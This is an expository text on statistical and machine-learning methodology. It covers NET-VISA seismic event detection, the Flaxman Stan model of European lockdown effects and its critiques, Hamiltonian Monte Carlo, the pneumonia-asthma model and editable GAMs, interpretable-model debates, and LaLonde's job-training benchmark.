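Cohen and colleagues argue that because the monitoring serves a treaty, decisions must be explainable in the physical terms that experts already use. NET-VISA's output meets much of this requirement. It gives each event's location, depth, time and magnitude, and lists the arrivals assigned to it. The event's score breaks down by station, so a seismologist can see which arrivals support the event and which stations count against it because they detected nothing.

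NET-VISA built the New Zealand event from three arrivals, one of them a shear wave at a New Zealand station where the faster compression wave that normally comes first had not been detected. Global Association's rules forbid that combination, and the nearest event it found was 8 degrees away. Analysts examined the recording, found the missing compression wave and added it by hand. The model scored NET-VISA's location as about 15 times more probable than the analysts', but the scores did not include the added arrival. One can therefore trace at least part of the disagreement to that arrival and check it against the recording.

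Analysts can also reject an event, move it or add one that the software missed. In the data centre's three-month test, about half of NET-VISA's events had no match in the reviewed bulletin, so checking events is still a large part of the analysts' work.

Specialists, more than the analysts on shift, can also correct the model's assumptions. The detection formulas alone contain about 25,000 weights, too many to read one by one, but a seismologist can plot a station's detection probability against distance and compare it with the records. Arora and colleagues consider several of the assumptions doubtful. For example, the model treats events as independent, although aftershocks near the Tohoku earthquake occurred at five times the normal rate for the whole Earth. It also ignores direction when calculating detection probabilities, although local geology can make a station more sensitive on one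 side than on another. Seismologists can change either assumption and test the revised model on past data.

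## Estimating the effect of lockdowns with a Stan model

In March 2020, European governments closed schools, banned public events and ordered lockdowns, often within days of one another. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate how much each measure had slowed the disease. They wrote a generative model of an epidemic in Stan and fitted it to daily deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May. There is no record of the same countries over the same weeks without the measures to compare their estimates with, whereas seismologists could compare NET-VISA's events with bulletins from denser regional networks.

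### From transmission to deaths

The central quantity is the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Case counts were a poor guide to R in early 2020, since most countries tested few people and kept changing whom they tested. Flaxman and colleagues therefore inferred R from deaths. *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) sets out the equations for a 14-country version of the model from April 2020, which differs from the published model in a few details.

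The first equation links the measures to transmission in one country on day t:

R(t) = R₀ × exp(−Σₖ αₖ Iₖ(t) − β I\*(t))

R₀ is the country's starting reproduction number. Iₖ is 0 before measure k begins and 1 afterwards, and αₖ is the effect of that measure, which is the same in all countries. The five measures are school closures, isolation of people with symptoms, bans on public events, advice on social distancing, and lockdown. A sixth indicator shows whether any measure is in force. β adjusts the effect of one measure for each country, and I\* shows when that measure is in force. The April version applies β to lockdown, while the published version applies it to whichever measure the country introduced last. The effects multiply because of the exponential, so a measure with α = 0.5 multiplies R by 0.61, a cut of 39%, whatever else is in force.

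The second equation turns transmission into infections:

infections(t) = S(t) × R(t) × Σₛ infections(s) × g(t − s)

The sum runs over earlier days s. S is the share of the population still susceptible, and g describes how long people take to infect others, 6.5 days on average. The third equation turns infections into deaths:

expected deaths(t) = IFR × Σₛ infections(s) × π(t − s)

IFR is the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, and π is the distribution of the delay from infection to death. Reported deaths vary around the expected number more widely than they would if deaths were independent.

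The delay from infection to death averages about 23 days, with a standard deviation of about 9. A sudden drop in infections therefore appears several weeks later as a gradual bend in the death curve, which on its own gives only a rough date for the drop. The model can date the drop more precisely because it assumes that R can change only on days when a measure begins.

### Pooling 11 countries

A hierarchical model treats each country's effect as a draw from a shared distribution and infers that distribution along with the individual effects. This is a compromise between fitting each country separately, which wastes information, and assuming that each effect is the same in every country, which is probably false.

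Suppose one country's deaths, taken alone, suggest an effect of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.4, while effects across countries average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 (invented numbers). Weighting each figure by one over its squared uncertainty gives

(2.0/0.4² + 1.5/0.2²) / (1/0.4² + 1/0.2²) = 1.6.

With a standard error of 0.1, the same country would get an estimate of 1.9. Through this effect, called partial pooling, countries with little data stay close to the average, as stations with few records do in NET-VISA.

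In the published model, only the last measure in each country has a country-specific effect. Every other effect is the same in Norway as in Italy. Flaxman and colleagues note that one country can therefore provide the evidence for a measure's effect, which the model then applies to all of them. This is useful if one country introduced a measure weeks before the others, but an unusual country can also distort the estimates everywhere.

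### How Stan explores the posterior

The model has dozens of unknowns, which is too many to tabulate the posterior. The simplest forms of Markov chain Monte Carlo propose a random change to the current values, then accept or reject it according to how the posterior probability changes. With this many unknowns, large random changes nearly always make the fit much worse, while small ones explore the posterior very slowly.

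Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids this problem by following the slope of the posterior. Imagine the current values θ as a ball's position on a landscape whose height is U(θ) = −log(prior × likelihood). Probable values lie in the valleys. Each round has four steps:

1. Give the ball a random push, by drawing a velocity v from a bell curve, with one component for each unknown.
2. Let it roll without friction. The computer approximates this in short time steps of length ε: it subtracts ε/2 times the slope from v, adds εv to θ, then subtracts ε/2 times the new slope from v.
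3. After a number of such steps, compare H = U(θ) + v²/2 at the start and the end. For a perfectly smooth roll H would stay constant, because the ball gains speed going down and loses it going up. The approximation introduces small errors, so accept the new position with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). Otherwise, record the old position again.
4. Throw away the velocity and give the ball a new push.

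For example, a single unknown with U = θ²/2 might start at θ = 1 with v = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. The slope at θ is θ, so v falls to 0.4, θ moves to 1.08, and v falls again to 0.292. H rises from 0.6250 to 0.6258, so the chance of acceptance is 99.9%. Strong pushes are rare, so the ball seldom stops high on the slopes. Over many rounds, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

If the ball rolls too briefly, it barely moves, and if it rolls too long, it may turn round and come back. The No-U-Turn Sampler, which Matthew Hoffman and Andrew Gelman devised and Stan adopted, chooses the length of the roll automatically. It extends the path forwards or backwards in time at random, doubling its length each time by adding one step, then two, then four. It stops when further rolling would bring the two ends of the path closer together, then picks a point from the path at random,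 favouring points with lower H. Extending the path in both directions keeps the long-run proportions correct. Stan also tunes ε during a warm-up phase.

The method needs a slope, so the unknowns must vary continuously, unlike the number of events in NET-VISA. It can also have trouble with hierarchical models. When the spread between countries is close to zero, every country's adjustment must be too, so the valley narrows sharply. A step size that works elsewhere in the landscape then sends the ball off course. H changes wildly, and Stan reports a "divergent transition" to warn that the sampler may have missed part of the posterior.

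### Checking the fit

Users normally run several chains from different starting points. If the chains have all explored the same posterior, their averages should differ by no more than expected from the variation within each chain. A statistic called R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and values well above 1 mean that the chains differ more than they should.

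Chains can converge to the same posterior even when the model is bad, so modellers also run posterior predictive checks. They draw parameter values from the posterior, simulate new data and see whether the real data look like the simulations. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) describe a similar check on estimates of past infections. They add a random delay between infection and death to each inferred fatal infection, then compare the resulting daily deaths with the real ones. According to Wood and colleagues, at least one group advising UK policymakers moved each recorded death back in time by a randomly drawn delay, and the check would have exposed this method as flawed. Early in an epidemic, most deaths follow short illnesses, so the typical delay is too long for them.

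Simulation-based calibration tests the inference on problems with known answers. The modeller draws "true" effects from the prior, simulates deaths from them, fits the model to those deaths and records where each true effect ranks among the posterior draws. After a few hundred repetitions, every rank should be about equally common. If the true effects rank at the extremes too often, the posterior intervals are too narrow. The test data come from the model, so passing does not show that real epidemics follow it.

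Flaxman and colleagues report checking convergence and posterior calibration. They compared forecasts with 14 days of deaths left out of the fit, refitted the model leaving out one country at a time, and varied the assumed delays.

### The published estimates

Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdown reduced R by 81%, with a 95% credible interval of 75% to 87%. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, if the model is right.) They said the effects of the other measures were not identifiable because the measures were introduced so close together. Averaged across the countries, R fell from about 3.8 to 0.66, or by 82%, so lockdown accounted for nearly all of the estimated reduction. They also estimated that 12 to 15 million people had been infected, and their figure for Spain closely matched a large antibody survey there.

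To estimate deaths averted, Flaxman and colleagues ran the model again with R held at its starting value, which gave 3.1 million more deaths (2.8 to 3.5 million). They call this scenario illustrative. Neither the estimate nor its interval accounts for frightened people avoiding one another without government orders, which would have lowered deaths, or for overwhelmed hospitals, which would have raised them. Others repeated the figure without these qualifications. *The coronavirus response*, an article on how governments used epidemic models, reports that readers had accessed the paper 250,000 times by June 2020, and that the Belgian state cited the paper in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

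### Two measures that start on the same day

A small invented example shows why estimating separate effects is so hard. Every country in some region closes schools and bans events on the same day, and R falls from 3 to 1.2, a cut of 60%. In the model's terms,

3 × exp(−(α_schools + α_events)) = 1.2, so α_schools + α_events = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92.

Closing schools could account for all of this reduction in R and the ban for none. Each could also have cut R by 37%, or one by 10% and the other by 56%. All these possibilities produce the same infections and deaths on every day, so more data on deaths would improve our estimate of the combined effect but not of how much each measure contributed.

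The model still returns an estimate for each measure, because each has a prior. Suppose one modeller is fairly sure that closing schools does little, and gives α_schools a bell-curve prior with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. This modeller is open-minded about events, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. A second modeller holds the opposite view. With unlimited data on the sum, they would publish these results:

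| | Schools cut R by | Event ban cuts R by | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First modeller | 10% (1–18%) | 56% (51–60%) | 60% |
| Second modeller | 56% (51–60%) | 10% (1–18%) | 60% |

Both fits would pass chain agreement and posterior predictive checks. If one country had banned events but left its schools open, and R there had fallen from 3 to 2, pooling data across countries would separate the two effects, showing that the ban cuts R by 33% and school closures cut it by 40%. But this requires the ban to have worked equally well in every country.

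Flaxman and colleagues gave each of the six effects the same prior, a gamma distribution with shape 1/6, shifted slightly so that a measure can raise R. Six draws from this gamma distribution add up to a standard exponential variable, which makes every size of total reduction in R about equally likely in advance. This is a sensible goal, but the prior also favours uneven splits between measures. For two measures that always start together, it implies a 72% probability that one of them accounts for more than nine-tenths of their combined α (ignoring the shift). An exponential prior on each effect would make that probability 20%, and the data cannot change the figure in either case.

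In *Identifiability issues in estimating the impact of interventions on Covid-19 spread*, Gustafsson, Jaldén and colleagues (2020) made the same criticism of the real model and credited the point about the prior to Nicholas Lewis. With a combined effect of about 1.75, the prior density is 0.0023 if the six effects are equal and 64.3 if one is dominant. The ratio of these densities overstates the difference in probability because the high-density region is small, but the prior clearly favours one dominant effect. Gustafsson and colleagues also simplified the model into a linear regression to find out how well the effects could be estimated from the real dates. Governments had introduced all the measures within 22 days, most of them in a single week. The smallest achievable variance for the sum of the effects was 6 to 20 times lower than for the individual effects.

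### Sweden and the last measure

Lockdown did not always start on the same day as the other interventions, so we might still be able to use the data to separate its effect from theirs. Sweden is the important case because it never imposed a lockdown and its R fell below 1 anyway.

In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, a critique published in *Nature*, Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) ran the original code to examine its results for Sweden, which had no lockdown. Sweden's last measure was its ban on public events, so the model applied the country-specific adjustment to that ban. The estimated reduction in R from the ban was 71% in Sweden (59% to 81%) and less than 2% in the ten other countries. Taken literally, these estimates mean that lockdown worked in the ten countries that chose it, and that banning events happened to work nearly as well in the only country that didn't.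 Soltesz and colleagues thought it more likely that the model attributes most of the reduction in R to whichever measure comes last.

Soltesz and colleagues tested this by changing the dates of the Swedish measures. Sweden limited gatherings to 500 people on 12 March and to 50 on 29 March, and versions of the code differed in which date they used for the ban. Sweden also moved older students to online teaching while keeping schools for younger children open, which could be recorded as a school closure or not. Depending on these choices, the last measure was the event ban, the school closure or the advice on distancing. In each case, the model attributed most of the effect to the last measure. Soltesz and colleagues added that the model could not be used during an outbreak, since nobody knows then whether the latest measure will be the last. They described the error as "mistaking assumptions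 for conclusions".

In a reply printed with the critique, Flaxman and colleagues agreed that they should have been more explicit about the large Swedish adjustment, and that data from a single country cannot separate the effects of the measures. They argued that they had aimed to find what worked in most countries. Under full pooling, which assumes that each measure has the same effect in every country, leaving Sweden out changes the estimates markedly. The published model gave consistent results whichever country they removed, and so did a new version with country-specific adjustments for every measure, which they recommended for future work. The posterior probability that lockdown was the most effective measure was 100% in both of these models, 96% when they averaged separate fits to each country, and 76% under full pooling.

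They also tested the model on simulated epidemics that kept the real dates. One measure cut R by an average of 59% and the others by about 5%, and an unrecorded influence began at a random time. Across 20 simulations of each setting, the model recovered the right answer.

The reply makes it harder to argue that the lockdown result came from the prior alone. But the estimates staying stable when Sweden is left out is weak evidence for the published model, because its special adjustment already limits how much Swedish deaths influence the shared effects. The simulations also assumed that R changes abruptly on the day of a measure. In reality, the most worrying unrecorded influence is people deciding to stay at home, which they probably did in the same fortnight that governments acted, rather than at a random time. Flaxman and colleagues say that the simulations do not rule out competing explanations.

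### Other models and later estimates

Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions are Non-Robust and Highly Model-Dependent*, compared three models on 14 European countries:

| What drives R in the model | Estimated effect of lockdown |
|---|---|
| Government measures | The most effective measure in the original 11 countries |
| How much people moved around | Little or none, as R was already very low when lockdown began |
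| Both | No consistent effect, though banning events helped |

The first two models came from Imperial College, where Flaxman and colleagues worked, and the mobility model had the best statistical support. The comparison is good evidence that the estimated effect of lockdown depends on the model, but it does not show that lockdown was useless. Lockdown works largely by reducing movement, so adjusting for mobility hides much of its effect, just as adjusting for prostaglandin would hide much of aspirin's. A model that predicts deaths better may also be no better at predicting what would have happened under a different policy. The more serious challenge is the claim that R had already fallen before lockdowns began.

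Wood and colleagues describe a refit of the Flaxman model for England in which R follows a smooth curve instead of changing in steps. In this refit, infections peak before lockdown. Wood and colleagues also reconstructed infections from deaths in ten countries across two waves. The peak coincided with a national lockdown only in Belgium's first wave and Italy's second. In the other cases, infections peaked before lockdown or began to fall without a full one. They say the results are still consistent with lockdowns having made the waves subside faster.

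Critics objected that a smooth curve might blur a sudden collapse at lockdown into an earlier, gentler peak. Wood and colleagues answer that the result survives a newer method without the smoothness assumption. They also cite a random survey in England that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun, which does not depend on the delay to death. The disagreement about lockdown's effect is due in part to the assumed distribution of these delays. Daniela De Angelis and colleagues, using a different model, still found R well above 1 until lockdown, but they got results like Wood's when they adopted his distribution. Wood and colleagues consider the alternative distribution implausible because it implies that so many people die within a day or two of their first symptoms.

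Later studies had more varied data. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tested three methods on US data and found that those without comparison groups tended to overestimate effects, because people had also changed their behaviour voluntarily. *Evaluating the direct effect of vaccination and non-pharmaceutical interventions*, a hierarchical analysis of 38 European countries over almost three years, found that stricter measures were associated with lower incidence, but their effectiveness differed substantially between countries. This is evidence against the assumption that most effects are the same everywhere. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* studied Europe's second wave and repeated its estimates under 86 conditions, including hidden influences on R. It estimated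 that night-time curfews reduced R by 13% (6% to 20%).

These results support the claim that some combination of orders and voluntary caution brought R below 1 in spring 2020, with lockdowns probably reducing it further. However, they do not establish 81% as the effect of lockdown orders.

### What publishing the code made possible

Flaxman and colleagues published their code, data and posterior draws, which is why critics could be so specific. Soltesz and colleagues could change a Swedish date and rerun everything else unmodified. They also noticed that Spain's self-isolation measure was dated 14 March in the code but 17 March in a figure in the paper. Wood could replace the step function while keeping the rest of the model. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) also released the code for their comparison in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*. Gustafsson and colleagues,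 among the sternest critics, said that such scrutiny depends on modellers sharing their code, as the Imperial team had done.

None of this made the original interval wider. The interval of 75% to 87% describes which effects are plausible if R changes only when governments act and the other assumptions also hold. When a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its unknowns matches the real process, more data will usually narrow the posterior around the least bad setting. A fuller statement of uncertainty would average over models M:

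P(effect | data) = Σ_M P(effect | data, M) P(M | data)

A single Stan program supplies one term of this sum. Adding more models helps only if they include a good one and the data can support it over the others. The models from the two modellers who disagreed about schools predict exactly the same deaths, so they would receive equal weight no matter how many countries we added to the dataset.

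## Why a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective

Forecasts of who will die of pneumonia are much easier to check than the lockdown estimates, which nobody could compare with a Europe that had stayed open. Hospitals soon learn what happened to each patient. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several models that predicted these deaths well, but decided that the most accurate ones were too risky to use on patients. One of the other models had learned that asthma, a chronic lung disease, lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia.

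### The models of the 1990s

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models for finding patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper than a hospital stay and usually more comfortable. The data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each patient's record had 46 features, such as age, temperature, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk under each model, fewer than 1.5% died. The eight models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

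In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They report that the project's best models were neural networks that learned to predict several related outcomes at once. On one of the project's two datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients, its AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

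The project nevertheless chose logistic regression. One of the methods tested produced readable if-then rules, including, on one dataset, the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the intensive care that lowered these patients' risk.

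Logistic regression had learned the same thing, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it. The researchers also knew several ways to fix asthma in the neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma column, but they worried that they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective, and nobody would have known to look for it.

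### How a generalized additive model works

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The version they used, called GA2M, also allows terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

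Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability p of death. The function g turns p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for two features together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

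Suppose the baseline risk of death is 10%, which is −2.2 in log odds. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If an 86-year-old has such a fever and every other term is zero, the total is about −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. Age alone would give 14%. For a 40-year-old without the fever, the age term is −0.27 and the risk is 8%. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting a term doesn't shift the model's predictions up or down overall.

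The training algorithm builds the curves from many small decision trees, which split patients by criteria such as being older than 66. It then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error. The final model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and ten for pairs chosen from the 1,035 possible. One of the pairs shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients. The algorithm also repeats the training on 100 random resamples of the data, and the spread of results gives each curve rough error bars.

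Caruana and colleagues compared this model with others on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table below includes random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
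| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M came first on one task and almost tied for first on the other. Much of its lead over logistic regression on pneumonia seems to come from the shape of its curves. The logistic regression used ranges defined by medical experts, such as age bands, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

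Asthma was the second term in the model, and its graph showed lower risk for patients who had it. One can repair the term by setting it to zero or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked protective too, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range that contained no patients because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero.

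### Who died, and who can go home

The models accurately predicted who died under the care then given, which is a question about association. Deciding who can safely be sent home is a question about an intervention, and a high AUC is not evidence that a model can answer it. The right correction even lowers the AUC, because raising the predicted risk for asthmatic patients who survived in intensive care makes the model rank the recorded deaths less accurately.

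An invented set of records shows how far apart the two questions can be.

| Patients | Care | Number | Died | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Intensive care | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Asthma | Home | 0 | – | unknown |
| No asthma | Hospital | 6,000 | 780 | 13% |
| No asthma | Home | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |

Across both kinds of care, 9.3% of patients without asthma died, compared with 5% of those with it. A model that predicts death using only asthma status will therefore correctly assign asthmatic patients a lower risk. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, it will send home every asthmatic patient.

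Let r be the death rate among asthmatic patients if doctors treated them at home. The recorded death rate for asthmatic patients is

5% × 1 + r × 0 = 5%,

so r has no influence on the data. If r is 4%, the new policy saves ten lives per thousand, perhaps because those patients avoid infections in hospital. If r is 20%, it kills 150 more people per thousand. Both values fit the records perfectly, and so does every other value from 0 to 100%. This is a failure of overlap, and no method can overcome it using these data alone, however readable or accurate the method is.

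Software may still return a risk estimate for asthmatic patients treated at home, even though the records contain none. Suppose we add a "treated at home" term to an additive model. Among patients without asthma, the odds of death at home are 0.14 times the odds in hospital, mainly because doctors sent the mild cases home. With no pairwise term for asthma and home treatment, the model applies the same factor to asthmatic patients and predicts that 0.7% of them would die at home. The model exactly matches the death rates of all three groups in the records. A pairwise term would let the effect of home treatment differ for asthmatic patients, but the records have no data to estimate it.

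The real data were worse than this example because all 14,199 patients were in hospital, so overlap failed for everyone. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this and stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That is plausible for a 25-year-old with a mild infection, but it fails for anyone whose risk is low because of the hospital treatment, and the asthma term suggests that such patients exist. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would show whether the assumption holds, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because some severely ill patients would have to stay at home.

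A second dataset did include patients treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used it to predict death, severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care. The best neural network was also trained to predict where each patient would be treated, which helped it estimate how ill the patient was. But where the patient was treated was not an input, so its forecasts still depended on patients getting the care doctors would normally choose, and it could not be used to compare the same patient's risk in hospital and at home.

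Besides receiving intensive care, asthmatic patients may have sought help sooner, which could also explain why they did well. The graph of the asthma term would look the same under either explanation, but the explanation matters when deciding whether to send these patients home. If doctors' treatment lowered their risk, sending them home would remove the benefit, whereas some of it might remain if they did well because they arrived at an earlier stage of the infection.

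In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld (2018) suggests adding the missing information to the model, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. After retraining, asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. This could work if only some of the asthmatic patients had seen a specialist. If all of them had, the model would again be extrapolating from patients without asthma.

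### Editing the curves by hand

Reading a model's curves is useful only if someone can act on what they show. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit these curves with a mouse. A user can flatten part of a curve, smooth it or force it to rise steadily. The tool shows how each edit changes accuracy and which groups of patients it affects, and it keeps a history so that users can undo their changes.

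A machine-learning researcher used it to edit the pneumonia model during a video call with a physician and two colleagues. In the original model, predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level for people 30 years younger. The team replaced the drop with a flat line. This lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 and wrongly moved two of the 28 affected patients into the high-risk group. The team also smoothed a sudden rise in risk between ages 86 and 87, which might have led doctors to underestimate the danger for patients just below that age. Finally, they set the asthma term to zero.

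Wang and colleagues call the asthma edit conservative, because one could argue that the term should be positive, and they say further experiments are needed. In the invented example, a term of zero would give asthmatic patients roughly the average risk of 9%, which is still less than half their risk at home if r is 20%. Other features may also contain traces of the same pattern, so a model retrained without the asthma column could recover part of the effect from wheezing, which is one of the 46 features.

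Some edits also depend on value judgments. A physician used GAM Changer on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure readings. Many of these readings were probably errors, but the physician thought a false alarm was better than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, one might edit in the opposite direction.

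In a user study, seven data scientists tried the tool on a model of loan repayment. All gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about what to edit. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five participants thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one to keep the curve simple and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another wanted to consult finance experts first. The study is evidence that people can use the tool, but it did not test whether their edits led to better decisions. Accuracy on old records cannot test this either, because good and bad edits can both lower it slightly.

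Large models are harder to check this way. The readmission model had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues could discuss only the top six terms for each of three patients. They suggest sorting terms by importance, for example by how much AUC falls when a term is removed. But an error that affects only pregnant women might barely change the AUC, so the term containing it could rank too low for anyone to review.

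### Do people notice a transparent model's mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2021) reports experiments on how people use readable models. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans and recruited 3,800 participants in total, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the weight it gave each feature, while others saw only its predictions.

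People who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at guessing its predictions, but no better at following its advice when the advice was good. The model priced some unusual apartments far too high, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and participants who saw the weights were worse at correcting these mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. Consistent with this, participants in a later experiment corrected the model more when the researchers drew attention to the unusual features.

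Other experiments have also found that extra information can make people too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) explained an AI system's recommendations to people doing tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. The explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendations, whether or not they were correct. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that people solving mazes relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the explanation made an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch.

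These results do not directly contradict Caruana and colleagues. In the apartment study, members of the public were asked to correct one prediction at a time, whereas the asthma problem calls for an expert to inspect the whole model before anyone uses it. A doctor has a strong reason to expect the line on the asthma graph to go up, but the study's participants had no such expectation about the weight on bathrooms, which was reasonable for most apartments. Still, the asthma story is weak evidence that doctors would find an unknown error on their own, because the pattern was already famous when the GAM Changer team opened the model. A better test would be to plant several errors in a medical model and compare how many of them doctors find with and without the curves.

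### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Caruana (2017) insisted in slides for a talk that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, even if its AUC is 0.95. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a broader argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Many researchers try to make a complicated model acceptable by fitting a simpler one that explains its outputs. Rudin objects that if the simpler model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

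Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as well. She argues that when many models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She therefore proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

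The pneumonia study fits this argument. One of the eight models in 1997 used nine variables and ten parameters, while the neural network used all 46 variables and about 600 weights, yet their error rates were within a percentage point of each other. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reviews similar cases in economics, where simple theories predicted choices between gambles nearly as well as flexible algorithms did, though more data might have given the algorithms an advantage. The 0.09 gap in AUC on the other pneumonia dataset may not contradict the argument, because the comparison there was with logistic regression, and a GA2M might have closed some of the gap.

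One reply to Rudin is that "interpretable" models may not be easier for people to understand. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this in two public-policy settings by asking people to predict a model's output and identify its most important features. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin, but people sometimes understood the black boxes as well as they understood the interpretable models. Weld accepts that an explanation of a black box may conceal important details, but thinks people could learn to trust one if they could keep asking follow-up questions.

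In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues instead that careful testing should matter more in medicine than being able to explain a model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. His argument is persuasive if the test measures what happens when doctors use the model. The pneumonia networks had passed a test on past patients, but that test could not reveal the danger of sending asthmatic patients home.

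Cooper and colleagues had already proposed a suitable trial in 1997. It would randomly give some clinicians access to the model, and every clinician would remain free to admit any patient. The model would have proved useful if clinicians with access sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well as the others. Such a trial could evaluate a neural network as easily as a GA2M. But researchers could remove the asthma term from a GA2M before enrolling the first patient, whereas they might learn of a similar error in a neural network only from the deaths it caused.

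## Checking causal estimates against randomised experiments

A randomised trial can test a causal method as well as a treatment. Researchers replace the trial's control group with non-experimental data, estimate the effect again, and compare the result with the trial's estimate. The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known such comparison in 1986, using data from a US job-training programme, and researchers still test new methods on his data.

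### LaLonde's job-training data

The programme, National Supported Work, gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training and then tried to find them jobs. The men were former addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. Training was assigned at random, so the difference in later earnings between trained men and controls is an unbiased estimate of its effect. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews LaLonde's study and four decades of responses to it. In LaLonde's sample of 722 men, training raised 1978 earnings by an estimated $886, with a standard error of $476.

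LaLonde then replaced the controls with men from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). The survey members were older, better educated and far more likely to be married. In 1975 they had earned about $14,000 (CPS) and $19,000 (PSID), compared with $3,000 for the men in the programme. LaLonde ran seven regressions that adjusted for such differences to varying degrees. With the original controls, the estimated effects ranged from $662 to $897. With the CPS men, they ranged from −$8,870 to $1,714, and measures of fit were little help in choosing among them.

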